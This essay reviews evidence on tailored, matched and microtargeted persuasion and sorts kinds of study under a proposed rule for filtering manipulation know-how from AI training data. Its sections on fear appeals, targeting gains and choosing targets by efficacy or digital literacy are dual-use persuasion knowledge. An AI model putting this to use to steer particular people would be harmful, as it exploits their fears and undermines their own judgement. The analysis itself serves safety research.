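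*Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (Hao, Goetze and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 24 randomised trials, with 11,754 participants who had long-term conditions such as heart disease or were at risk of them, and pooled 18 of the trials. Effects are given in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. People who received tailored messages were 0.29 standard deviations more active than those who received no messages, but only 0.16 more active than those who received general health information.

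If the standard deviation were 3,000 steps a day, tailored messages would add about 870 steps compared with no messages and 480 compared with general information. General information would account for roughly the other 390, though the two estimates come from different sets of trials. Hao and colleagues judged half of the trials to have a moderate to high risk of bias, and found no strong evidence that any theory or method of tailoring worked better than another. Tailoring seems to help people exercise a little more, but the trials do not show which piece of knowledge used to match messages to people is responsible.

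*Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* (Cherian, Warlen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier, much larger analysis by Krebs and colleagues covered 106,243 participants, and that 56 percent of women in the tailored programmes had mammograms, compared with 50 percent in the comparison groups. But *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* lists it among analyses whose comparison groups received no active programme. Some of the 6-point difference is probably due to the reminder itself, which a generic letter could also have provided.

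The same pattern appears in computer programmes for smoking and drinking more generally. *Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Reducing Behavioral Risks of Cardiovascular Disease* summarises an analysis of 34 trials of such programmes. Their effect was 0.22 standard deviations when compared with a placebo, such as unrelated material, but only 0.10 when compared with another active programme.

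*A Meta-Analysis of Web-Delivered Tailored Health Behavior Change Interventions* (2013) compared tailored with non-tailored web programmes across 40 studies and 20,180 participants. In *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (2022), Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues report that the correlation between receiving tailored material and the outcome is usually 0.06 to 0.10 in large analyses, including the 2013 one and the one by Krebs and colleagues. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.12 to 0.20 standard deviations, so the estimate of 0.16 for exercise is typical.

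Tailoring looks more effective when judged by the number of successful trials. Latimer and colleagues found that tailored messages increased exercise more than a control message in 10 of 12 studies. However, they counted a study as a success if it had a significant result at any time point, and all 12 studies relied on self-reported exercise.

Some trials have found no benefit from tailoring. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation* describes a trial in Zambia that sent men text messages about circumcision, which lowers the risk of HIV. One group received messages suited to how firmly each man intended to have the procedure, and another received untailored messages. Uptake in both groups was no different from that in the control group. A trial in Iran had the same result for blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. Neither trial is strong evidence against tailoring, because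 the untailored messages did not work either, and tailoring cannot improve much on a message that people ignore. Untailored reminders did increase circumcision in a trial in South Africa and Uganda. Very few studies have measured what personalisation adds to such messages.

A more detailed experiment with smokers suggests that the depth of tailoring matters. In *Web-based smoking-cessation programs*, researchers gave 1,866 smokers nicotine patches and a web programme with five components, each in two versions. Three were texts with either deep or shallow tailoring: a success story, a message about the results of quitting and a message about confidence. The other two were how personal the source seemed and whether smokers received the material once or several times. The researchers randomly assigned smokers to a selection of the 32 possible combinations. Six months later, the deeply tailored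 success story and the more personal source had the largest effects on whether smokers had quit. Quit rates also rose with the number of deeply tailored texts.

This is some of the best evidence that knowing more about a person gives more influence over them, because the depth of tailoring was randomised. But the participants had signed up for help with quitting and had every reason to answer the questionnaire truthfully, while a manipulator's target may be less cooperative.

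### Matching a message to what a person wants

Most of the health programmes described above assume that people want the same things and differ mainly in what they believe or do. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues use sunscreen to illustrate the problem with this assumption. If someone doubts that sunscreen matters for health, a typical tailored programme supplies more arguments about health. But a person who cares little about health might respond better to an argument about looking good. Fitting a message to a person's goals, values or needs is called motivational matching. It is closer to what people usually fear from a manipulative AI than a quit-smoking questionnaire is.

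Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants and found an average correlation of 0.20 between receiving a matched message and being persuaded. If two groups were the same size and half of all the people in them agreed to a request, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that 60 percent agreed after a matched message and 40 percent after the comparison message.

The correlation again depended on the comparison message. It was 0.30 when that message conflicted with people's motives, such as an appeal to conservative values sent to a liberal, and 0.17 when the message was generic. In the imaginary groups, the gap between the two messages would be 30 percentage points in the first case and 17 in the second. Much of the advantage of matching may therefore come from avoiding messages that put people off. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out that if so, a single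 generic message could achieve similar benefits without the expense of assessing anyone.

The figure of 0.17 is still about twice the usual effect of tailoring in health, but it may overstate how well matching works outside a laboratory. About 64 percent of the studies used college or university students. The benefit declined substantially over time and was smaller for health than for consumer products. Among patients and people at risk of disease, the correlation was below 0.10. It was 0.08 for self-reported behaviour and 0.18 for behaviour that researchers observed. Results also varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from about −0.38 to 0.66. A negative correlation means that matching made the message less persuasive, so someone with a single chance to persuade a safety inspector could not count on matching to help.

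In the experiments where researchers measured people's motives directly, for example with a questionnaire, the correlation was 0.17. Where they inferred motives from membership of a group, such as a nationality, it was 0.14, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone without a good way to measure a person's motives might therefore do almost as well by guessing from demographics. This conclusion is tentative because the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, and the few studies that tried both approaches tended to find an advantage for measurement.

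Matching a message to a situation worked better than matching it to a person's own characteristics, with a correlation of 0.22 compared with 0.17. For example, people usually eat chocolate for pleasure and granola bars for health, so it makes sense to advertise the chocolate's taste and the granola's nutrients. Other experiments first put people in a certain frame of mind, perhaps by having them think about safety, and then showed them a message that matched it. Neither approach requires knowing anything about the particular person, so some knowledge about matching is useful even to someone who cannot assess individuals at all.

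### Personality matching on Facebook

The best-known test of psychographics took place outside health. In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported three experiments with Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They matched the advertisements to either extraversion (how outgoing a person is) or openness (how drawn a person is to new ideas and experiences). Facebook let advertisers select users by their "Likes", the pages they had endorsed, but not by personality. Earlier research had linked particular Likes to personality traits, so the researchers could reach a mostly extraverted audience without giving anyone a personality test.

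Matched advertisements produced up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. These are large relative increases in very small numbers. The biggest experiment, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million people and led to about 390 purchases. If half of those people had seen matched advertisements and half mismatched ones, a 50 percent increase would have meant 234 purchases compared with 156, or 78 more.

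The three ingredients came from different sources. The method for inferring traits from Likes had been published, and the researchers wrote the advertisements using knowledge of which messages suit which traits. Facebook held the personal data and used it to target the advertisements for them, as it later did for the holiday travel ads.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that the researchers had not randomly assigned users to advertisements. Within each audience, Facebook's delivery system determined who saw which advertisement, and it was designed to find people likely to respond. Suppose keen shoppers buy at a rate of 10 per 10,000 and everyone else at a rate of 1 per 10,000. If keen shoppers made up 20 percent of the extraverts who saw the matched advertisement but only 10 percent of those who saw the mismatched one, the purchase rates would be 2.8 and 1.9 per 10,000. The matched advertisement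 would appear to be 47 percent more effective even if matching had no effect.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's delivery system was very unlikely to explain their results. They had a reasonable point, because a system that simply favoured one advertisement, or found better customers in one audience, could not make each advertisement do best with the audience it was written for. But a system that chose viewers separately for each combination of advertisement and audience could produce that pattern, and outsiders cannot check how Facebook chose viewers.

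Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues left the Facebook experiments out of their analysis for two reasons. Including them and another very large study would have raised the average number of participants per study from 293 to 40,655, and the numbers of people who saw each advertisement were so uneven that they indicated a lack of randomisation. The remaining evidence comes mostly from small experiments on students, and about 87 percent of the results concern attitudes and intentions, not behaviour.

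## A difference of kind or of degree

The population–individual rule separates knowledge about groups from knowledge about particular people. But most of what researchers know about persuading particular people also comes from studying groups, such as extraverts or smokers with little confidence, so the two kinds of knowledge may differ only in degree. Developers could still draw a line between them, but they would need a reason for where they put it.

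### Effects on one type of person

An average effect covers everyone in a study. A conditional effect covers only people who share stated characteristics, so it depends on the type of person as well as the message. The conditional effect of message m on people of type x is:

τ(m, x) = E[Y(m) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here Y(m) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without message m, and X is the person's characteristics. E means the average, and the vertical bar limits it to people whose characteristics are x. If m is a leaflet about chest infections in children and x is "smokers with young children", then τ(m, x) is the leaflet's average effect on those parents.

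Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, estimated conditional effects in an experiment with more than 53,000 college students in New York. Some students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37 percent. The researchers then used an algorithm that repeatedly split the students by characteristics such as age and grades to find groups between which the effect differed most. The estimated effects for individual students ranged from about 0 to 15 points.

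An estimate for one student is still a group average, even though it looks like knowledge of an individual. The researchers calculated it by comparing similar students who had and had not received the reminders.

Every average effect is also conditional on who took part. The Nigerian vaccine experiment covered only unvaccinated adults who use Facebook, which is already a type of person. A researcher could narrow the type further to women, then to women under 30, then to those who also distrust doctors. Each step makes the finding more useful for choosing a message for one such woman, but leaves fewer people to compare. The formula doesn't define a point at which the finding stops being about a population.

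### How much targeting adds

The targeting gain is how much more someone achieves by giving each person the best message for their type than by giving everyone the single best message:

targeting gain = E[max over m of τ(m, x)] − max over m of E[τ(m, x)]

The first term is the average effect across types when each type receives the message that works best on it, and the second is the average effect when everyone receives the one message with the highest average effect.

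Suppose a health department is promoting a vaccine to two equally common types of people. One type mostly worries about falling ill, and the other mostly worries about infecting relatives. Message A is about protecting oneself and message B is about protecting one's family. Their effects on vaccination, in percentage points, are:

| | Worried about themselves | Worried about relatives | Average |
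|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Message B | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Best message for each type | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The best single message is A, with an average effect of 4 points. Perfect targeting achieves 5.5, so the targeting gain is 1.5.

Perfect targeting requires the department to know everyone's type. If it reads each person correctly with probability p, and sends the message that suits the type it reads, its average effect is:

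½[6p + 1(1 − p)] + ½[5p + 2(1 − p)] = 1.5 + 4p

At 70 percent accuracy, targeting yields 4.3 points, only 0.3 more than sending A to everyone. At 62.5 percent, both approaches yield 4 points, and below that the department would do better to stop targeting.

This arithmetic supports the rule, because a filter would not have to remove every method of reading people. If the filter lowered a system's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, the system's best possible result would fall from 5.1 points to 4, which would eliminate the benefit of targeting.

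Mistakes can do far more harm than they do in this example. Yale Alumni Magazine describes a survey experiment in which voters read about a candidate who promised either to work for the middle class or to represent the interests of Latinos. Latinos rated the candidate about the same after either message. Non-Latinos who read the message meant for Latinos rated the candidate about 25 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read the generic one. If the targeted message had gained 5 points among Latinos, more than five in six of the people who received it would still have had to be Latino for the campaign to benefit.

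### Which numbers the rule would remove

In the vaccine example, the average effects of 4 and 3 points and the equal frequency of the two types are population-level findings. The four conditional effects (6, 2, 1 and 5) are matching knowledge, and a questionnaire that identifies people's types with 70 percent accuracy is a reading method, so the rule would remove both. A particular person's type is personal data, which a training-data filter cannot control.

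The 5.5 points and the targeting gain of 1.5 are harder to classify, since they depend on the conditional effects but describe the whole population. The rule could safely keep them, because a paper that reported only these figures would show that targeting is worthwhile without showing how to do it.

Averaging discards information about how people differ, which is the best reason to think that the line between averages and conditional effects is principled. Anyone who has the four conditional effects and the share of each type can calculate the averages, but they can't work backwards from one average, because an average of 4 could come from effects of 6 and 2, 4 and 4, or 10 and −2.

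However, several averages together can reveal how a message affects different types of people, even when no single average does. Suppose message A has an average effect of 5.2 points in a town where 80 percent of people mostly worry about themselves, and 2.8 points in a town where 20 percent do. If each type responds the same way in both towns, the effect must be 6 points for people who mostly worry about themselves and 2 points for everyone else. A system trained on hundreds of campaign evaluations from places with different populations could make many such comparisons, at least roughly, even though each evaluation would pass the filter.

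### When differences between people matter

People can respond very differently to a message even when targeting offers no gain. If message B raised vaccination by only 1.5 points among people worried about relatives, message A would be better for both types. The department should then send A to everyone, even though it works three times as well on one type as on the other. Similarly, the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that if a treatment harms everyone, the best policy is to treat no one, however much the harm varies.

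Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, call differences "actionable" when the best message varies from person to person. They imagine a company that texts customers either that a sale is ending or that few items are left. In one version, average spending is 24.5 with the first text and 26.5 with the second, and choosing a text by each customer's income raises it to 26.9. In the other, the averages are 19.5 and 31.5, and choosing by income adds nothing. Income changes customers' responses by the same amount in both versions, but in the second version, one text is so much better that almost no one should receive the other.

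The gain also depends on whether the same people respond to every message. If a patient who ignores one reminder would ignore them all, knowing about that patient does not help anyone choose which reminder to send.

Shchetkina and Berman then measured the gain in two large trials of text messages encouraging flu vaccination. In a trial of 22 messages at Walmart pharmacies, choosing a message for each patient improved on the best single message by 4 percent. In the other trial, which tested 19 messages, the gain was 18 percent. If the best single message led 30 in every 100 patients to get vaccinated, these gains would raise the number to about 31 in the first trial and 35 in the second. Shchetkina and Berman attribute the difference largely to the second trial's more relevant information about patients. Knowing more about people did increase the gain there, as the rule's supporters would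 expect.

Estimates of the gain from matching messages to individuals can easily be too high. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with the Walmart trial, which had 680,000 patients. Picking the message with the highest estimated effect for each patient appears to raise vaccination by 20 percent, but the highest of 22 uncertain estimates is likely to be high partly by luck. Some published findings about which messages work best for which people probably have the same flaw, so removing them from training data would hinder a manipulator less than the published figures imply.

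### The argument for a difference of kind

The case for treating the two kinds of knowledge as fundamentally different can be set out as an argument:

1. An average effect does not reveal how a particular person differs from the average.
2. Steering a particular person requires knowing how that person differs.
3. Therefore, average effects do not help anyone steer a particular person.

The conclusion does not quite follow even if both premises are true. Someone who knows that Ruth responds 2 points more than average to a message still needs the average to know how well the message will work on her. But if the premises were true, average effects would be useless on their own, which would justify most of the rule.

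### Whether averages describe individuals

There is good evidence that group results can misdescribe individuals. For example, faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Advising a typist to speed up in order to make fewer mistakes would therefore have the opposite effect, even though the finding about the group is true.

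Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tested how common such mismatches are. They used six datasets of repeated measurements, either people's own records of their feelings or researchers' recordings of their heart activity. For each pair of measurements, they calculated the correlation across different people at one moment and the correlation within each person over time. On average, the two agreed in only four of nine comparisons. The correlations also varied two to four times as much between people as between snapshots of the group.

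In one dataset, 78 people rated their feelings four times a day for 30 days. The correlation between fear and avoiding activities averaged 0.46 across people and 0.23 within individuals, with wide variation between individuals. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism*, points out that a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. A manipulator who relied on the group result to scare one of these people away from something could make them more likely to approach it.

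Fisher and colleagues, in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability*, argued that group findings apply to individuals only if a process is ergodic, meaning that it works the same way in everyone and stays stable over time. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied that this condition is stricter than necessary. A group pattern can hold for individuals once researchers account for how those individuals differ, so the match between group and individual is a matter of degree. They also pointed out that randomisation lets researchers interpret a treatment effect as the effect on the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. Most of the campaign findings that the rule keeps are estimates of such effects, whereas Fisher and colleagues studied correlations.

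Even in a randomised trial, the average effect may not describe most people, because a positive average can hide those whom the message put off. *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* warns that psychologists often fail to report how many participants showed the effect they describe. Dividing people into groups may not solve the problem, because researchers often do not know which characteristics to group them by, as *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* observes.

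The premise that averages do not reveal how a person differs is therefore sound, and it applies to conditional effects too.

### Persuading a stranger

The weaker premise is that steering a person requires knowing how that person differs from others. Doctors regularly choose treatments for individuals based on averages. Lundh summarises an analysis of 409 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, in which 42 percent of patients responded to the therapy, compared with 19 percent of the control groups. Lundh argues that a therapist cannot learn from such results how best to treat a specific patient, and notes that attempts to predict which patients will benefit from which therapy have not been very successful. But a therapist who knows nothing else about a new patient still has good reason to expect therapy to help more than no therapy.

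A manipulator facing a stranger is in the same position. In the vaccine example, someone who cannot tell what a person worries about does best with message A, which has an expected effect of 4 points, or 73 percent of what they could achieve with perfect knowledge of the person's type. The average is the best available guess about a stranger, but it becomes less accurate the more people differ.

If everyone responds alike, the average is nearly all a persuader needs. At the opposite extreme, one message moves one type of person by 10 points and the other type by −10, and a second message does the reverse. Both averages would be zero, so someone who knew only the averages would have no way to influence anyone, and the rule would remove all of a manipulator's advantage. Political advertising provides some of the best evidence on which extreme is closer to reality.

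In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks, they randomly assigned new samples of Americans to watch campaign ads or an ad for car insurance. On average, a campaign ad changed how favourably people rated a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

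Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small averages like these conceal large effects on certain people, though many researchers had suspected they do. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for people inside and outside the most contested states. The team concluded that campaigns should think carefully before spending heavily on tailoring ads.

Their results still allow for some gain from targeting. When they divided people by party and by whether they lived in a contested state, the effects on favourability had an estimated standard deviation of 0.15 points, three times the average effect. Part of that variation comes from differences between ads. Targeting could multiply the average effect of 0.05 points, but the result might still be small. Democrats also responded more strongly to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones. The surveys did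 not measure personality or moral values, so the results do not rule out a gain from psychographic targeting.

Other research has found more variation. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected particular groups, so knowing the average would have been useless in that case.

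### Gains from a single trait

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the targeting gain directly in a study published in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they began by showing video ads to more than 23,000 people. Some ads were about a US immigration bill and others about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The researchers used the results to find which ad worked best overall and to train a model that predicted which ad would work best on people with given characteristics.

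They then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to see the best ad overall, a random ad, or an ad the model picked for them using one to four characteristics, such as party, age and moral values. The rest, a control group, received only basic information. When the ads aimed to change opinions on a single policy, choosing an ad by one characteristic was about 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best ad.

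Using more characteristics added no further benefit. The gain differed substantially between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting offers a real advantage but is "clearly not mind control".

A trait such as party affiliation divides a country into a few very large groups, so a finding about how each group responds looks much like a population-level finding. If the rule keeps such findings, a system retains the knowledge that produced all of the measured gain in this study, but removing them would also deprive a health department of findings about which messages work on parents or older people. The detailed personal profiles that most worry people are easier to tell apart from public health research, but they added nothing to the gain in this study.

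One reason may be that the model could only choose among existing videos. A system that wrote a new message for each person might make better use of detailed knowledge, although *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that customised AI-written messages had no clear advantage over a single generic one.

Political campaigns put considerable effort into learning which ads work best. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Campaigns presumably run such tests because knowing an ad's average effect helps them persuade voters.

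The argument for the rule therefore needs the more modest premise that steering a person *as effectively as possible* requires knowing how that person differs from others. Removing individual-targeting knowledge would deprive a manipulator of the gain from targeting but leave the average effect. In the vaccine example, the manipulator would lose 1.5 of 5.5 points, or 27 percent of the influence that perfect targeting provides. With a gain as large as the 70 percent in the advertising study, the loss would be 0.7/1.7, or 41 percent. A rule that reduced influence by that much could be worth having, but it would make only a difference of degree, and its value would vary by setting.

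### Knowledge of why people are persuaded

Mechanism knowledge, which is general knowledge of why people are persuaded, is neither a population-level finding nor individual-targeting knowledge. For example, people tend to do what they see others doing, and they often try harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain.

Lundh divides psychology into three branches that study persons, populations and mechanisms, and compares them to the branches of genetics. One geneticist may study how an individual inherits a trait, another how common a gene is in a population, and a third how molecules copy DNA. Lundh uses "mechanism" for brain processes and the way the brain handles information, so the influence of other people's behaviour fits the category only loosely. But the comparison shows that a division into populations and individuals is incomplete, because an explanation of how something works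 is a different kind of knowledge from a measurement of how often it happens or a description of one person.

The New York reminders show how closely mechanism knowledge is tied to the other kinds. Their designers wanted to use people's aversion to losses and the effects of making plans and commitments. One text warned students that they would probably pay more for college the next year if they did not renew their applications. The resulting rise of 6.4 points is a population-level finding, but the principle behind the warning applies just as well to a single student. Someone who wanted to pressure that student could ask what the student most feared losing and build a message around the answer.

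Mechanism knowledge can also partly replace matching knowledge. Someone who knew that message A works by drawing attention to a person's own risk would expect it to work best on people who already worry about their health, even without seeing the figures of 6 and 2.

Such guesses are not always right. Athey, Keleher and Spiess needed a large experiment to find that the best policy gave priority to students with a middling chance of renewing. By reminding only half of all students, it achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone. Giving priority to the students least likely to renew performed very poorly, though it would be natural to expect reminders to help them most. A system without matching knowledge would have to guess, and some of its guesses would be worse than treating everyone the same.

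Removing mechanism knowledge as well would make those guesses harder, but it would also do more damage to public health. Average effects describe only messages that someone has already tested. When a new disease appears, a health department has to write messages before any trial has finished, so it relies on knowing why earlier messages worked. The same knowledge would help a system write a message for any person whose fears and hopes it had learned in conversation. The distinction between populations and individuals does not settle whether to keep this knowledge, so developers would have to weigh the two uses against each other.

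## Eight kinds of document the rule must sort

A developer who adopts the population–individual rule has to apply it to documents, many of which mix averages, conditional effects and knowledge of mechanisms. The rule can also be read in at least three ways, which can lead to different decisions about the same article.

### Three readings of the rule

Under the measurement reading, the rule keeps a document if the researchers recorded outcomes only for groups, such as counties, and removes it if they recorded outcomes for individuals.

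Under the conclusion reading, a document stays if its main result is an average and is removed if its main result is a rule for treating particular people, such as "send message A to anyone who mostly worries about their own health".

The use reading depends on what someone could do with the text. It removes only passages that would help someone assess a particular person and choose what will influence that person.

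The measurement reading requires the least judgement, because most articles state who took part and what the researchers recorded. The use reading requires the most, because the developer has to imagine what would help a manipulator. The rule's original wording combines the conclusion and use readings. It keeps text that reports an average and removes text that helps to steer a person, so it contradicts itself on a text that does both.

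### Advertising trials that report group results

All three readings keep the doctors' and nurses' trial of holiday ads. The researchers used only county and zip-code data and estimated an average effect. Removing the trial would deprive health departments of good evidence that short ads can change behaviour during an epidemic.

The readings disagree when researchers follow individuals. In the Nigerian experiment by Evans and colleagues, each participant reported whether they had received a vaccine. The measurement reading would therefore remove the experiment, although its result is also an average. The same reading would remove most trials of reminder letters and counselling, and with them much of the evidence the rule is meant to protect.

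Results for subgroups raise a different problem. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (Muñoz Cordero, Romero Feregrino and colleagues, 2026) analyses five campaigns that a Mexican vaccination association ran on Facebook and Instagram in 2021 and 2022. Meta, which owns both platforms, randomly withheld the ads from some eligible users. It then polled people in both groups and gave the association the difference in favourable answers, broken down by age and sex.

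The campaigns cost $215,600 in total. In the four where people were asked how important vaccination was, favourable answers rose by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. A campaign aimed at women aged 18 to 44 in four large cities raised confidence in the vaccine's safety by 2.4 points, but nobody measured whether any of the campaigns got more people vaccinated.

The conclusion reading keeps this analysis. The measurement reading also keeps it if only the data the researchers saw counts, because Meta recorded individual answers but gave them only totals. Under the use reading, the breakdown by age and sex is a borderline case, because someone choosing an ad for a 30-year-old woman could use its conditional effects. In one campaign, the perceived importance of a booster dose rose by 5.5 points among women aged 25 to 34 and fell by 0.6 points among men of the same age.

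But they would be a poor guide. The article's abstract reports stronger effects among women and younger people, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the sexes on any question, and a difference by age only for the vaccine's perceived effectiveness. Muñoz Cordero and colleagues also recommend segmentation, partly because the women's campaign increased ad recall by 11.6 points, far more than any other. However, that campaign showed each person its ads 7.7 times on average, compared with about twice in the others, so repetition may explain the difference.

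A strict use reading would remove the breakdown by age and sex and keep the rest. Medicine would then lose a routine check on whether a programme is failing older people or women, even though age and sex reveal little about any one person. It seems better to keep such broad breakdowns, although they can help with targeting. In the political advertising study by Tappin and colleagues, choosing an ad by a single characteristic produced the whole gain from targeting.

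### Experiments that learn what to send to whom

Some experiments estimate an average effect and also produce a rule for choosing each person's treatment. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) studies ways to discourage people from sharing false claims about COVID-19. A chatbot showed more than 15,000 Facebook users true and false posts and asked which ones they would share.

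In a learning stage, the researchers tried 40 combinations of warnings, tips and other messages on 4,761 people. An algorithm increasingly assigned newcomers the treatments that had worked for similar people. The researchers used the results to build a targeted policy, a rule that chose one of four messages for each person based on their characteristics. They then recruited another 10,531 people and randomly assigned them to the targeted policy, one of the four most promising treatments or no treatment.

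People who received no treatment said they would share 46.6 percent of the false posts. A nudge to think about accuracy reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, while fact-check labels had no detectable effect. The targeted policy reduced sharing by 2.0 points, so it was no better than giving everyone the nudge.

The researchers also estimated the effect of a simpler policy that chose only between the nudge and Facebook's tips for spotting false news. It would have reduced false sharing by 3.3 points, or 1.0 more than the nudge. They had not registered this analysis in advance, so the gain is less certain than the effect of the nudge. The policy would have given the tips to about a fifth of people, who tended to be less familiar with digital technology and slightly older.

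The measurement reading removes the whole article. The conclusion reading gives no single answer, because the article contains both average effects and a rule for individuals. The use reading removes the parts about targeting and keeps the rest, so health departments would still learn that fact-check labels made no detectable difference.

Even then, some of the remaining group comparisons could help a manipulator. Among people who received no treatment, those with below-median digital literacy were 10.1 points more likely to share a false post. Health educators need to know this to help the right people, but a propagandist could use it to decide whom to approach.

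The HeartSteps trial reported an average effect of prompts that were already tailored to each person's situation. HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk, and 44 adults used its first version for six weeks. Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app randomly decided whether to send an activity suggestion suited to the user's current circumstances. This is a micro-randomised trial, which randomises the same people repeatedly. It allowed up to 9,240 random decisions (44 people × 42 days × 5 a day).

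A suggestion to take a walk added an average of 59 steps, or 24 percent, over the next half hour. The effect started at 271 steps and shrank over the six weeks. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

The conclusion reading keeps this result because it is an average over people and moments. The result shows that timely prompts can work, but not which prompt to send to a particular person. The measurement reading removes it because the app recorded each person's steps.

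The use reading keeps the average but also has to deal with the trial's other outputs. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe how the HeartSteps team used data from the first version to simulate users, which helped them choose an algorithm to personalise walking suggestions in the second. Gazi and colleagues stress that such systems are designed for a subpopulation rather than one individual, and that a new trial rarely includes anyone from the previous one. Even an algorithm that personalises prompts therefore starts from other people's data.

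Other researchers have used HeartSteps data to study people more closely. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* treats each of 27 users as a separate environment for learning when to send suggestions. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* models ten participants from a later, year-long trial. The use reading would remove much of this work. Designers of health apps would then know that prompts help on average, but know less about when a prompt gets someone walking and when it only annoys them.

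### Research on fear

A fear appeal describes a threat and recommends a way to avoid it. One example is the "Tips From Former Smokers" ad featuring a man with a hole in his throat. Dolores Albarracín and her colleagues pooled the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering more than 27,000 participants, and found that the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of about 0.27 standard deviations. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Albarracín says that the team identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

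*Threatening communication* reaches a more cautious conclusion from six studies that measured behaviour. The studies separately varied how threatening the message was and how able people felt to do something effective about the threat (efficacy). A stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, by 0.31 standard deviations. Raising efficacy had a larger effect, 0.71 standard deviations, but only when the threat was high.

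Six studies are a small basis for a general rule, but the larger literature contains little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the CDC favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

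The measurement and conclusion readings both keep a meta-analysis of fear appeals, because its data points are the results of whole studies and its main result is an average. The use reading is harder to apply to the explanation of when fear works. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises the leading theory, which is that people who feel threatened try to deal with the danger if they feel able to act, perhaps by getting vaccinated. If they feel helpless, they try to deal with their fear instead, by avoiding or dismissing the message.

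This is mechanism knowledge. Someone who wanted to frighten a particular person into acting could first find out whether that person felt able to act, and someone with worse intentions might choose a target who felt helpless. In *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, the statistical path from threat through fear to health discrimination was 0.36 among people with low efficacy and 0.14 among those with high efficacy. The path to preventive behaviour was 0.03 in the low-efficacy group and 0.24 in the high-efficacy group. These associations do not prove that helplessness makes frightened people discriminate, but they suggest how a manipulator might use the theory.

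A health department needs the same theory to avoid frightening people without giving them a way to protect themselves. If a developer removed the theory and kept the averages, the training data would show that fear often works but not when it is likely to fail, which could make the system's health campaigns worse.

### A counselling manual and a questionnaire

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling in which the counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed it, and the *Motivational Enhancement Therapy Manual* (Miller and colleagues, 1992) adapts it for people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks open questions, reflects the answers back, listens for any sign that the client wants to change, and doesn't argue if the client resists.

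Counsellors often ask clients to rate how important a change is on a scale from 0 to 10. If the client says 4, the counsellor asks why the answer was not 0. The client then has to give reasons for changing, and people often find their own reasons more convincing than someone else's.

The manual contains no measurements of people, so the measurement reading does not determine whether to remove it. The conclusion and use readings both remove it, because nearly all of it concerns how to understand and influence one client. A manipulator could use the same questions to draw out someone's reasons for making a bad investment.

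This would be a serious loss for medicine, since counsellors use the method with people who drink, smoke or have stopped taking their medication. A system trained only on trial results might be able to report that the method helps some patients, but it would be much less useful for teaching counsellors. Removing the text to prevent manipulation would also be awkward, because Miller and Rollnick have written that motivational interviewing is not a way of tricking people into doing what someone else wants, and a counsellor who uses it honestly relies on the client's own reasoning.

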